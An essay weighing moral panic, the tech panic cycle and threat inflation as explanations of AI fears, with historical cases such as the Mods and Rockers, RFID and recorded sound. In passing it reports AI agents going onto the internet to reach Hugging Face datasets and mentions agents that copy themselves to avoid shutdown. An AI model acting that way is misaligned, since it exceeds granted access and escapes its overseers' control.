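# Moral Panic, Technology Panic and Threat Inflation as Explanations of AI Fears

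## Three ways of saying that AI fears are exaggerated

Moral panic, the tech panic cycle and threat inflation are three theories of how people come to fear something more than they have reason to. Sociologists devised the theory of moral panics to explain public outrage at British youth groups in the 1960s. The tech panic cycle is a Washington think tank's model of how the public receives new technologies. Threat inflation is a term from security studies, where scholars have applied it to the American case for invading Iraq, among other things. Sceptics now use all three to argue that fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is out of proportion to the danger.

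A warning from 2023 is an example of what each theory is meant to explain. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and classed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and a public list of signatories was meant to show them how many experts shared that concern.

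Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement on AI extinction risk. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are among the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Other signatories, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, had no obvious stake in an AI company. The release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in it that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

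The statement contains no argument, no evidence and no probability. A reader who accepts it does so on the strength of the names.

### How each theory explains the statement

A moral panic is an episode in which a society treats a person, group or condition as a threat to its values, with more alarm than the harm warrants. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, based the idea on the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, whose seaside disturbances were presented by newspapers as a national menace. The threat is exaggerated by the press, politicians and moral entrepreneurs, who campaign for society to recognise something as a threat and control it. They supply a folk devil, someone to blame, who becomes the focus of wider anxieties. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, considers this link to wider anxieties essential, and says that those who raise the alarm always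 see the offence as a symptom of a deeper malaise. Attention then moves on, though new laws and police powers may remain.

On this reading, Hinton and his co-signatories are the accredited experts who appear in every moral panic, and the folk devil is a machine. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, think the authorities, who turn on a marginal group in a classic panic, are here the chief executives and chief scientists of AI builders, raising the alarm about their own product. The alarm advertises the product's power and draws attention away from the energy, water and labour it uses. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had made much the same complaint on the day the statement came out. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted her charge that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract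 everyone from their data theft, biased systems and other practices.

In the tech panic cycle, a model from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), people fear a new technology mainly because it is unfamiliar. In this model, fear rises while few people have used the technology, peaks, and fades as they get to know it. ITIF is a think tank whose stated mission is to speed up innovation. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) blame campaigners who raise money on alarm, older industries that feel threatened and journalists who want clicks for stoking fear. They expect the public to lose its fear of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) much as it lost its fear of cheap novels and gramophone records.

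ITIF also answered the statement directly two weeks after it appeared, in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) by David Moschella, a fellow there. He writes that he first thought the signatories must be seeing something he was not. He then listened to their broadcast interviews and heard only old fears, like those in stories from *Frankenstein* to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A surprising number of the signatories brought up students using chatbots to write their essays. He advised governments to be patient and start with existing laws.

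Security scholars look first at who gains from a fear. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, set the standard definition of threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Elites can do this without lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on why American leaders overstate foreign dangers, gives the example of someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and backs the warning with stories from the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the speaker has stressed that an avalanche is possible without saying how likely it is, and listeners who cannot check for themselves come away too frightened. The fear also outlasts the danger, because the agencies and industries that depend on the response still need a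 reason to exist.

The 2023 statement fits the ski-slope pattern fairly well. It names the worst possible outcome without giving a probability, and some of its best-known signatories run companies that know more about their systems than any outsider can. Undark magazine asked what readers should make of an alarm from the people who design and deploy the technology. One answer comes from security studies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential danger from AI as a "securitising move", meaning a claim that brings political attention, authority and resources to an issue by presenting it as a matter of security. Still, the statement is only 22 words long, which leaves little room for a probability, and omitting one is weak evidence of an intent to inflate the threat.

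### What the theories share and where they part

Anyone who explains AI fears as moral panic, technology panic or threat inflation is claiming that people show more concern about AI than the evidence warrants, and is offering a cause for the difference.

C is fairly easy to observe in polls, headlines and bills. W is much harder to establish, and users of the three theories judge it in different ways. Cohen distinguishes two kinds of exaggeration: people may think a problem is worse than more reliable sources indicate, or they may give it too much weight relative to more serious problems. Bender's complaint is mostly of the second kind, since she thinks that talk of monsters crowds out attention to harms already under way. ITIF relies on history, as does *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which places AI at the end of a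 series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 forecast of an age of famine. Such a series leaves out the warnings that came true, because people don't call those panics. Security studies relies on the judgement of a disinterested expert, but it is not obvious who that would be for AI.

None of this is unique to AI. Garland observes that disputes about proportion tend to be intractable, because they usually require measuring the potential threat as well as the harm so far. For extinction, there is only a potential threat to measure. The three theories try to explain why C is high, so a sceptic has to estimate W some other way.

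In other respects they differ a good deal.

| | Moral panic | Tech panic cycle | Threat inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the alarm | Press, politicians, moral entrepreneurs | Advocacy groups and older industries under threat | Elites who gain from the response |
| Target | A folk devil who stands for wider anxieties | The new technology | An enemy or danger that justifies a policy |
| Role of the media | Create the stereotype and profit from it | Chase clicks and rarely correct the record | Pass on claims from above without enough checking |
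| Expected course over time | Sudden rise and fall; controls may remain | Rise, peak and decline as people use the technology | Lasts as long as the interests behind it |
| Usual policy advice | Resist harsh new controls; look for the underlying problem | Hold off on rules aimed at the technology | Test the claims independently before paying for a response |

The row on the course over time matters most for testing the theories. If nearly everyone uses AI daily ten years from now and fear of it is as high as ever, that would count heavily against the tech panic cycle. A scholar of threat inflation could still explain it by looking for organisations with a stake in keeping the fear alive. The theories also differ on the role of the media. In Garland's account, the press is typically the main driver of a moral panic, whereas Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace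 of Ideas*, found that the White House made the inflated claims in the debate over Iraq and faulted the press for failing to stop them.

The theories can be combined. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, treats a technopanic as a moral panic about a technology and threat inflation as the rhetorical device that drives it. But combining the theories makes their predictions less distinct, because both fear that fades and fear that persists can then be counted as confirmation.

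Writers who agree that AI fears are exaggerated also disagree about policy. Grady and Castro want lawmakers to put rules aimed at generative AI on hold until the hysteria passes. Luccioni and LaCroix, who also speak of a panic, want institutions to hold the companies accountable and to use existing regulation to do so.

### Which fear?

"Fear of AI" covers at least seven worries that have little in common beyond the name:

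- AI will put large numbers of people out of work. Luccioni and LaCroix report that employers gave AI as a reason for more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026, though they suspect that it often serves as a pretext.
- Chatbots and AI companions will harm children. Protection of the young, Thierer notes, is the typical motive in panics about new media.
- Convincing fake audio and video will mislead voters and spoil elections.
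- AI will make cyberattacks easier, or carry them out. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet to get at datasets hosted by Hugging Face, another AI company.
- China will reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before the United States and use it to dominate the world.
- Data centres will strain power grids and water supplies. New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction.
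- AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This is catastrophic AI risk, the subject of the 2023 statement.

Different AI fears rest on different kinds of evidence. An engineer can already measure how much power a data centre draws from the grid. Job losses show up late in labour statistics and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes, and there are no statistics on extinction. The fears also come from very different people, including residents near a building site and a chief executive in San Francisco.

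People can think one danger is exaggerated and still be alarmed about another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that some of those actors probably believe the story and others may be inflating the threat on purpose. It mainly argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting such a race. Its scepticism about China supports its alarm about superintelligence, because belief in an imagined race may start a real one.

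Moschella lists twelve fears about AI and answers them one at a time, on the principle that AI looks less frightening that way. His answers are of different kinds. On jobs, he appeals to history, in which predictions of the end of work have always failed. On faked videos, he points to countermeasures under development. On machines that surpass people in general intelligence, he replies that this "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". That is a technical forecast, and past false alarms about employment do not support it. If the forecast is wrong, his reassurance about such machines fails, even if he is right about jobs.

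Luccioni and LaCroix give a more general reason for caution. They argue that "AI" does not refer to a single thing, so a claim about one system may not hold for another. A small model that helps climate scientists has little in common with a giant chatbot except the label. They apply this reasoning to fears too, seeing talk of machines beyond human control as panic but local resistance to data centres as a direct reaction to real burdens.

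### Explaining a fear and refuting it

Each theory explains why people are afraid. Sceptics often conclude from such an explanation that the fear is mistaken, but this does not follow. Cohen warned against this inference in his introduction to the third edition of his book (2002), where he wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it does not exist. Garland adds that the problem behind a panic may turn out to be serious, trivial or imaginary. Frightening rhetoric does not show that a threat is unreal either. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) uses China and climate change as its two examples of American politicians persuading through fear, and their rhetoric about climate change is not evidence that the climate is stable.

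Either side can also explain the other's beliefs by motive. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the arguments of speakers on both sides of the AI debate. One speaker attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, and two attributed public fear to fiction and culture. Six speakers on the pessimistic side attributed the lack of caution to complacency and denial. A discreditable motive can't be enough to refute a belief, because both camps would then be refuted and AI would have to be both dangerous and safe.

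Explanations of this kind do have some force, and it is possible to say how much. Suppose that people raise this sort of alarm about every major technology, whether or not it is dangerous. Then the alarm carries no information. In probability theory, someone who hears an alarm should multiply the prior odds of danger by

P(alarm | danger) ÷ P(alarm | no danger),

the chance of hearing it if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if not. When the two chances are equal the ratio is 1 and the odds stay put. A person who thought a catastrophe 5 percent likely before reading the 2023 statement should still think it 5 percent likely afterwards. So a perfect explanation of the alarm would cancel it as evidence and do no more than that. To bring the figure below 5 percent, a sceptic needs evidence about AI.

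This objection is stronger against the 2023 statement than against most warnings, because the statement offers only testimony. Even so, the sceptic has to make the case for each signatory separately. A wish to impress investors might explain a chief executive's signature, but not Robock's. When a warning comes with experiments or incident reports, readers can check those without asking about anyone's motives.

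Garland describes how the scholar Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that one social menace after another was overblown, set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography was a major problem on the web. His investigation persuaded him that there was a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and he ended up trying to raise public concern.

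## AI fear as a moral panic

Cohen, then a doctoral student, worked out the theory of moral panics from a single case, the disturbances involving Mods and Rockers at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. In the Vice interview *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, he recalled spending the day in the clubs and on the beaches, then changing into a suit to question police and magistrates in the evening. Anyone who calls the fear of AI a moral panic is saying that it resembles what he saw there.

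### The Mods and Rockers

Easter Sunday 1964 was the coldest for eighty years. The young people who had come to Clacton, a small resort on the east coast with few amusements, were bored, and a rumour went round that café owners were refusing to serve some of them. Groups scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police arrested 97 people. Cohen acknowledges that the weekend was unpleasant and at times frightening, but local officials put the damage at only £513. Of the 24 people who went to court, one had obtained an ice cream by fraud, and about a tenth faced charges involving violence.

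On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report on the story. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". There was little other news that weekend. Similar fights had broken out at the seaside for years without much notice, and Cohen argues that the papers presented the Mods and Rockers as new to justify covering them.

When one boat had been overturned, reporters would write "boats". At Whitsun they described deserted beaches in Brighton, though people had stayed away because of bad weather. They also assumed the trouble would recur, and television interviewers asked young people what they were planning for the next bank holiday. "Mod" had referred to a style of dress, but now a scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to provoke hostility.

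This coverage created a folk devil, the affluent young thug who rode down from London in a gang to terrorise holidaymakers. Hardly any of this picture was accurate. Most of the young people came by train or coach or hitched a lift, and Cohen found no structured gangs. The Clacton defendants had an average of 15 shillings each for the whole weekend. The favourite evidence of their wealth was the story of a boy who told the Margate magistrates he would pay his £75 fine by cheque. He admitted three days later that he had no bank account, but someone was still telling Cohen the story at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

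Next, editors, bishops and politicians manned the moral barricades, in Cohen's phrase. A Brighton MP told the Commons that it was almost as if an earthquake had hit the town. A Margate magistrate called the offenders "Sawdust Caesars", and the press took up the name. Most of these people saw the seaside trouble as part of a general decline that also included pregnant schoolgirls, long hair and peace marches. Experts and commentators often blamed boredom or too much money. Some people reasoned that fines wouldn't hurt the young if they were rich, and proposed confiscating their scooters or sending them to labour camps.

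The new controls cost Brighton an extra £13,000 in police overtime over four bank holidays, about ten times the recorded damage at the first four resorts put together. Police searched teenagers for drugs and weapons and gave some of them "free lifts" out of town. In Southend they took away boys' belts, so the boys had to hold up their trousers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, adds that the government strengthened a drugs law already going through Parliament and introduced a law on criminal damage in direct response.

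Cohen also suspected that the reaction made the behaviour worse. He took the idea from Leslie Wilkins, who had described a loop in which punishment cuts a group off from ordinary society, its members come to see themselves as outsiders and break more rules, and this brings more punishment. At Clacton the main rivalry had been between Londoners and locals. The division into Mods and Rockers hardened afterwards, partly because of the publicity, and on later bank holidays people came hoping to see trouble. But the loop is hard to demonstrate. Critcher judges that Cohen's research showed a clear pattern in how society reacted but revealed much less about what the reaction did to the young people.

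### Where panics come from

Cohen thought the Mods and Rockers attracted so much anger because they stood for something that bothered people about a newly affluent Britain. Stuart Hall and colleagues took this idea much further in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), their study of the alarm over mugging in 1972 and 1973. Police chiefs and judges told journalists that street robbery was a grave new threat. Newspapers put these claims into their readers' language and then presented them back to the authorities as public opinion. Coverage peaked when three Birmingham youths received unusually long sentences. Hall and colleagues argued that the panic displaced anger about Britain's structural problems onto young black men and helped to justify a wider campaign for law and order.

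Their claim that street robbery had not increased was controversial from the start. According to Garland, the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed their reading of the statistics and their view of how people ought to respond to violent crime. Garland also reports a broader criticism by the sociologist Paul Rock, that analysts of moral panics often fail to show that the deeper anxiety exists or that it caused the outcry. The same criticism applies to claims that fear of AI is really about something else.

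The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who also drew up the usual five criteria for recognising a moral panic, compared three accounts of how one starts:

- **Grassroots.** Ordinary people are already anxious about a real or imagined threat, and the panic expresses it.
- **Elite-engineered.** A powerful group stirs up fear of something that it knows to be exaggerated, to distract people from problems it can't or won't solve.
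- **Interest-group.** The pressure comes from the middle ranks of society, such as professional associations, religious groups, campaigners and the police.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that elites were marginal and that the most effective panics combined grassroots feeling with middle-class agitation. Critcher's example is the American alarm over missing children in the 1980s. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy called Adam Walsh in 1981, his parents became prominent activists, and campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. The campaign led to two federal laws. In 1985 the media began to attack the inflated figures, and attention declined.

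### The case for an AI panic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" that followed as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. Researchers had been giving such estimates for years. Much of what suddenly alarmed people was not new, as with the fights at Clacton, and a sceptic can fairly say that fear jumped because the post spread, rather than because anyone had found the danger to be greater. But the sceptic also has to account for the Hugging Face incident, only two months earlier.

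Moral entrepreneurs are easy to find too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where content creators who normally make videos about subjects like romance novels and tech tips came for advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting such creators. This seems to fit Goode and Ben-Yehuda's interest-group account, though organised campaigners can still be right.

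Fear of AI also spreads to related grievances, much as the scooters led to talk of long hair. At the protests that Luccioni and LaCroix describe, posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Someone wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The word "AI" now covers all of these targets, and saying it is enough to get a speaker booed at an American graduation ceremony.

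Writers suspected of secretly using AI are the people who most resemble Cohen's Mods. Luccioni and LaCroix report that amateur detectives hunt for such writers, and that some authors have lost book deals, places on prize lists or their jobs on suspicion alone. Early studies found that detection software was biased against non-native speakers, and the accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Cohen's theory fits this fear very well, because the accused don't have much power and bear a stigma that they can hardly disprove.

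The moral panic model fits catastrophic AI risk less well. In his 2002 introduction, Cohen asked why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, did not lead to a full moral panic about racism in the police, even after an official inquiry had condemned it. Part of his answer was that a panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power, and the police were not one. AI builders aren't one either. The machine is easier to denounce, but Wilkins's loop needs people who come to see themselves as outsiders because they are labelled that way. If alarm about AI feeds on itself, it must do so in another way, perhaps by convincing investors and governments that the technology is too powerful to leave to their rivals.

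### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix made an argument of that kind in November 2026, starting with the term "AI". John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it in the 1950s to attract funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Luccioni and LaCroix find it vague in three ways. People use it for different things, including a programming method, a chatbot, a network of data centres and a superintelligence that doesn't exist. There is no agreed test of what qualifies. And the things called AI may share only a history and marketing, rather than a common nature. Yet the term carries prestige and suggests a mind at work.

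This vagueness feeds the panic, they argue, because it lets people slide from one meaning to another without noticing. Someone reads about a chatbot, then about a hypothetical superintelligence, and comes away imagining one powerful agent that is getting out of control. That reader loses sight of the engineers, managers and investors who made particular decisions. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a single menace then help the companies, which also want people to believe that AI is a single, immensely powerful thing.

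Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic inverted because the leaders of AI companies raise the alarm themselves, and because the folk devil is an imaginary, almost human version of the companies' own software. These leaders also ask for vast amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build the technology before China does. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the warnings and the promises work together, since the danger justifies spending on safer systems and the expected benefits justify giving the companies more authority. Drawing on Hall and colleagues, they argue that debate about whether a future machine will escape control distracts people from the questions of who owns the data and who gets the profits.

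The list of harms that they think the panic hides is long:

- **Energy and pollution.** By one estimate, replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with searches by AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, nearly half the average load on the American grid. Some new data centres burn gas on site because they can't wait for a grid connection. Executives justify the damage by promising that AI will fix the climate, though large language models have so far proved of little use for that.
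- **Work.** Companies cut jobs in the name of AI before they have shown that it makes anyone more productive. In one study, 56 percent of companies that announced cuts saw their share price fall over the following months.
- **Education.** Universities promote AI across the curriculum and then punish students for using it, which lets them treat a failure of their own as a decline in student morals.
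- **The arts.** Illustrators, costume designers and game animators report losing work. Of the visual artists polled in a 2026 study, 99 percent disliked AI.
- **Liability.** Families are suing OpenAI over deaths that they link to ChatGPT. Luccioni and LaCroix see these as ordinary claims about a dangerous product, which debates about machine autonomy only confuse.

To hold the companies accountable, they want courts and regulators to apply negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright law, and companies to disclose the energy and labour behind each system. They also want workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Like them, most people who explain AI fear as a moral panic are critics of the industry. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on the blog fromjason.xyz, quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, dismissing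 the AI apocalypse as a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She complained that the story diverts attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue persuasively that the term "AI" is vague. Anyone who says that "AI" will cure cancer or end the world should have to say which system would do it and how. But a fear about AI can still be specific. For example, "agents that can copy themselves to other computers may be impossible to shut down" is a claim about a specific ability, and engineers can test it.

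The idea that fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms is much weaker. Luccioni and LaCroix offer no measurement of public attention, and some of their own evidence points the other way. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 US midterm elections, only two months after the panic over extinction odds. The opposition might have been stronger without the talk of extinction, but nobody has shown that.

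The inversion is also not as new as they suggest. Garland cites a 1995 study by Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton, which found that producers of acid house records tried to start a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves because outrage was free publicity. So an industry can profit from fear of its own product. Whether AI builders are doing so is disputed, and researchers' public resignations seem unlikely to be a form of advertising.

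Luccioni and LaCroix also assume from the outset that the uncontrollable machine is fiction. They regard the Hugging Face incident as a corporate security failure that talk of "rogue" agents helped to excuse. It may well have been a security failure, but a company can be negligent because it ran agents whose behaviour it could not predict. In that case, the fear of losing control and the demand for accountability are about the same event.

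### The extinction panic of the 1920s

*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares the present mood with that of the 1920s. People in both periods had lived through a pandemic and were watching startling new technologies arrive, and those in the 1920s had also just fought a world war. Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College and researches the history of Western fears of extinction, thinks such fears flare up when science, technology and geopolitics change quickly, and die down as people absorb the changes.

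Some of the most eminent people of the day expected disaster. In his September 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wrote that mankind now had the tools for its own extermination, and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both socialists, were just as gloomy. Machines frightened people too. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), intelligent robots wipe out humanity. When it opened in Tokyo in 1923, it so disturbed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, that he set out to build kinder robots.

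Harper calls these elite panics, in which prominent people worry about keeping their privileges as society changes. He puts today's politicians, executives and technologists in the same tradition. His account is closest to the elite-engineered one, except that his elites seem to believe what they say. The motive he gives them is hard to test. Churchill and Haldane disagreed about most things, and fear of losing their privileges does not obviously explain both men's views on bombs.

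Harper does not think a panic has to be baseless. He attributes some earlier scares, such as the predictions of famine in the 1960s and 1970s, to faulty or misapplied science, but says the nuclear fears of the Cold War were "grounded in all-too-real threats". The 1920s are a mixed precedent, because robots did not replace human workers, but a single bomb had destroyed a city within 21 years of Churchill's essay. Harper takes some comfort from humanity having survived so many predictions of its end. That comfort should be small, because no one would be left to make the observation if any of those predictions had come true.

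Harper objects to fatalism. He recalls a dinner at which a student, convinced that climate collapse was coming, asked whether she and her friends would need to buy guns. In his view, a fear of extinction becomes a panic when people decide that humanity is too selfish and violent to save itself, since they then have no reason to try. This test differs from Cohen's, which depends on exaggeration. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and campaigns for a treaty may be exaggerating, but is not panicking in Harper's sense.

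Harper himself wants governments to take the risks of AI seriously, through well-funded public programmes and international cooperation, rather than leave them to private companies and billionaires. He cites as a precedent the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments signed it in 1925, less than a year after Churchill warned that poison gas warfare was only beginning. No army used chemical weapons on a European battlefield in the Second World War.

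## AI fear as one more technology panic

Harper describes a rise and fall in fears of extinction. ITIF sees this pattern as the usual course of fear about any important new technology, and places AI partway through it.

### The curve and its causes

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn drew the curve for ITIF in September 2015, in a report on privacy. They presented it as the counterpart of the "hype cycle" described by the research firm Gartner, in which excitement about a new product soars, collapses and then settles at a realistic level. People see through marketing hype, Castro said in ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015), but most lack the same scepticism about warnings. The cycle has four stages, with a turning point at the end of each of the first three:

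- **Trusting Beginnings.** Few people have the technology and hardly anyone worries about it. Then privacy advocates raise the alarm, at the Point of Panic.
- **Rising Panic.** Journalists and politicians spread the alarm until it peaks, at the Height of Hysteria.
- **Deflating Fears.** People use the technology, see what it is good for and worry less, until they reach the Point of Practicality.
- **Moving On.** Most people no longer believe the warnings, and the advocates start on the next technology.

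Castro and McQuinn's historical examples included the Kodak camera of 1888 and the transistor. According to *Panic in Privacy City* (Henwood, 2015), a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator, they also placed newer technologies on the curve, with facial recognition and behavioural advertising near the top. People still argue about both eleven years later, so fears can take a long time to subside.

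ITIF objects to these panics because they do damage. In its summary of the 2015 report, ITIF cited a survey in which seven in ten consumers said that privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. It also blamed privacy advocates for some of the delay in adopting smart meters and electronic identification. In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), Castro advised governments to act on clear harm and not on polls. Thierer spoke at the launch and liked the report, but complained in the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015) that it avoided the question of what harm would be serious enough to panic about. This is a large gap, because people can't use a model built only from false alarms to recognise a real threat.

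In May 2023 Grady and Castro extended the model from privacy to fears of every kind and named four drivers of all tech panics: elitism, legacy industries, antitech crusaders and the news media. By elitism they mean educated people's disdain for whatever has just become popular with the masses, such as dime novels or nickelodeons, the five-cent cinemas of the 1900s. Monks who copied books by hand, an early legacy industry, disliked the printing press. Among the crusaders, Grady and Castro single out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that superhuman AI will kill everyone. His non-profit received nearly $15 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020.

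These motives are plausible, but they are easy to attribute to the wrong people. Castro and McQuinn had accused privacy professionals of inflating risks to keep themselves in work. Thierer, who knew many of these professionals, replied that most spent their time calming such fears. The list also leaves out everyone who benefits when the public is not worried, including companies with a product to sell. ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but it too has a cause, which is faster innovation. Even Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks fear of AI is a panic, wrote in an essay for his firm, a16z, that impugning people's motives isn't sufficient and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

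### Counting articles about radio tags

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags are small devices that a reader can identify wirelessly. Toll passes, travel cards and the implants that identify lost pets contain them. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) plotted the number of articles on RFID privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015 to show the panic over the tags as a curve.

A count like this measures how much journalists write about a worry. It doesn't show how many people share the worry or whether the danger is real. Counts for almost any subject fall once it stops being news.

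Jordan Frith, a professor of communication at Clemson University, gives a history of the tags that roughly fits the rise and fall of fear ITIF describes, but not ITIF's explanation for it. In *Radio-Frequency Identification* he writes that Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when shops had barely begun to use it. Shops have only recently started to tag individual items on a large scale, and hardly anyone has noticed. In ITIF's model, people lose their fear because they use the technology and come to understand it, but the fear of RFID faded before shops used it widely.

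Frith suggests two other explanations. One is that phones and browsing histories now reveal so much that a tag on a jumper seems minor. The other is that protests scared companies into adopting better privacy practices, though Frith says it's impossible to know for sure. In 2003 the clothing company Benetton ended a trial after protests by the consumer group CASPIAN, and Walmart gave up a "smart shelf" that photographed shoppers when they picked up a tagged product.

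ITIF had taken part in this dispute. According to ITIF's *RFID* (2006), its president, Robert Atkinson, debated CASPIAN's head, Katherine Albrecht, at a conference in May 2006 and argued that she vastly overstated the risks. Nine years later, ITIF used the dispute as a model case of panic. Atkinson may have been right about the risks, but ITIF was not a neutral judge of which side had overreacted.

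Opinion surveys are a better test than article counts, and ITIF used one in *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016). The Pew Research Center had asked Americans about six situations in which they would trade personal information for a benefit. They were most willing to accept the oldest technologies, such as workplace cameras and loyalty cards, and least willing to accept newer ones, such as smart thermostats and car trackers for insurance. Opinion of the cameras also seemed to have improved. In a different survey in 2005, 15 percent of respondents agreed with employers using them to catch thieves, while 54 percent in the Pew survey found this acceptable.

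ITIF admitted that the two surveys used different methods. The comparison also has a survivorship problem. Technologies that people go on disliking tend to disappear from the market, as Google Glass did, so the old technologies in any survey are mostly ones people came to accept. ITIF did make a testable prediction that worries about thermostats and car trackers would decline if Pew asked again in a few years.

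### Recorded sound, from Edison to the recording ban

Grady and Castro examine three earlier panics, over printed books, recorded sound and film. The panic over recorded sound most resembles today's arguments about generative AI, because musicians feared for their jobs and the ownership of their work, while others feared for the nation's morals.

Thomas Edison invented his phonograph in 1877. The next year *The New York Times* warned that nobody would dare to speak freely at home any more, and suggested hanging Edison. Early recordings were poor, so live musicians had little to worry about. By the new century the sound had improved, and some artists were living entirely off records. The composer John Philip Sousa then published an essay, "The Menace of Mechanical Music", predicting that singing would no longer be a fine accomplishment. Grady and Castro, who date the essay to 1908, treat this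 period as the Point of Panic.

After sound films arrived in 1927 and jukeboxes around 1932, cinemas, hotels and restaurants could have music without hiring a band. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians unsuccessfully asked federal regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio. Newspapers had already blamed jazz, which records had helped to spread, for suicide, murder and delinquency among girls, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro call this the Height of Hysteria and add that racism towards Black music contributed to it.

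By 1942, records filled 55.9 percent of the music time on 796 American radio stations. That year the musicians' union, under James Petrillo, banned its members from making recordings. In one poll, 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties for its members. In Grady and Castro's account, the fears then faded and people moved on.

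The alarm about tooth decay fits ITIF's model well, but the alarm about work fits it much less well. Grady and Castro call the fear of job losses unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows, and they note that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. But the union was worried about musicians who played in radio studios, restaurants and cinemas in the 1930s. A station that fills more than half its music time with records needs fewer of them, however much live music earns today.

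Sousa had also asked whether manufacturers could make thousands of copies of a composer's work without violating his rights, and Grady and Castro accept that the question was legitimate. Congress answered it in 1909 by giving composers a royalty on mechanical copies. So both the composers and the union got money from their complaints. The fear died down after a settlement rather than after people discovered it was unfounded.

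Film offers a clearer example of the change of mind that ITIF expects. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, said that cinema was to a considerable extent responsible for a rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

### Generative AI on the curve

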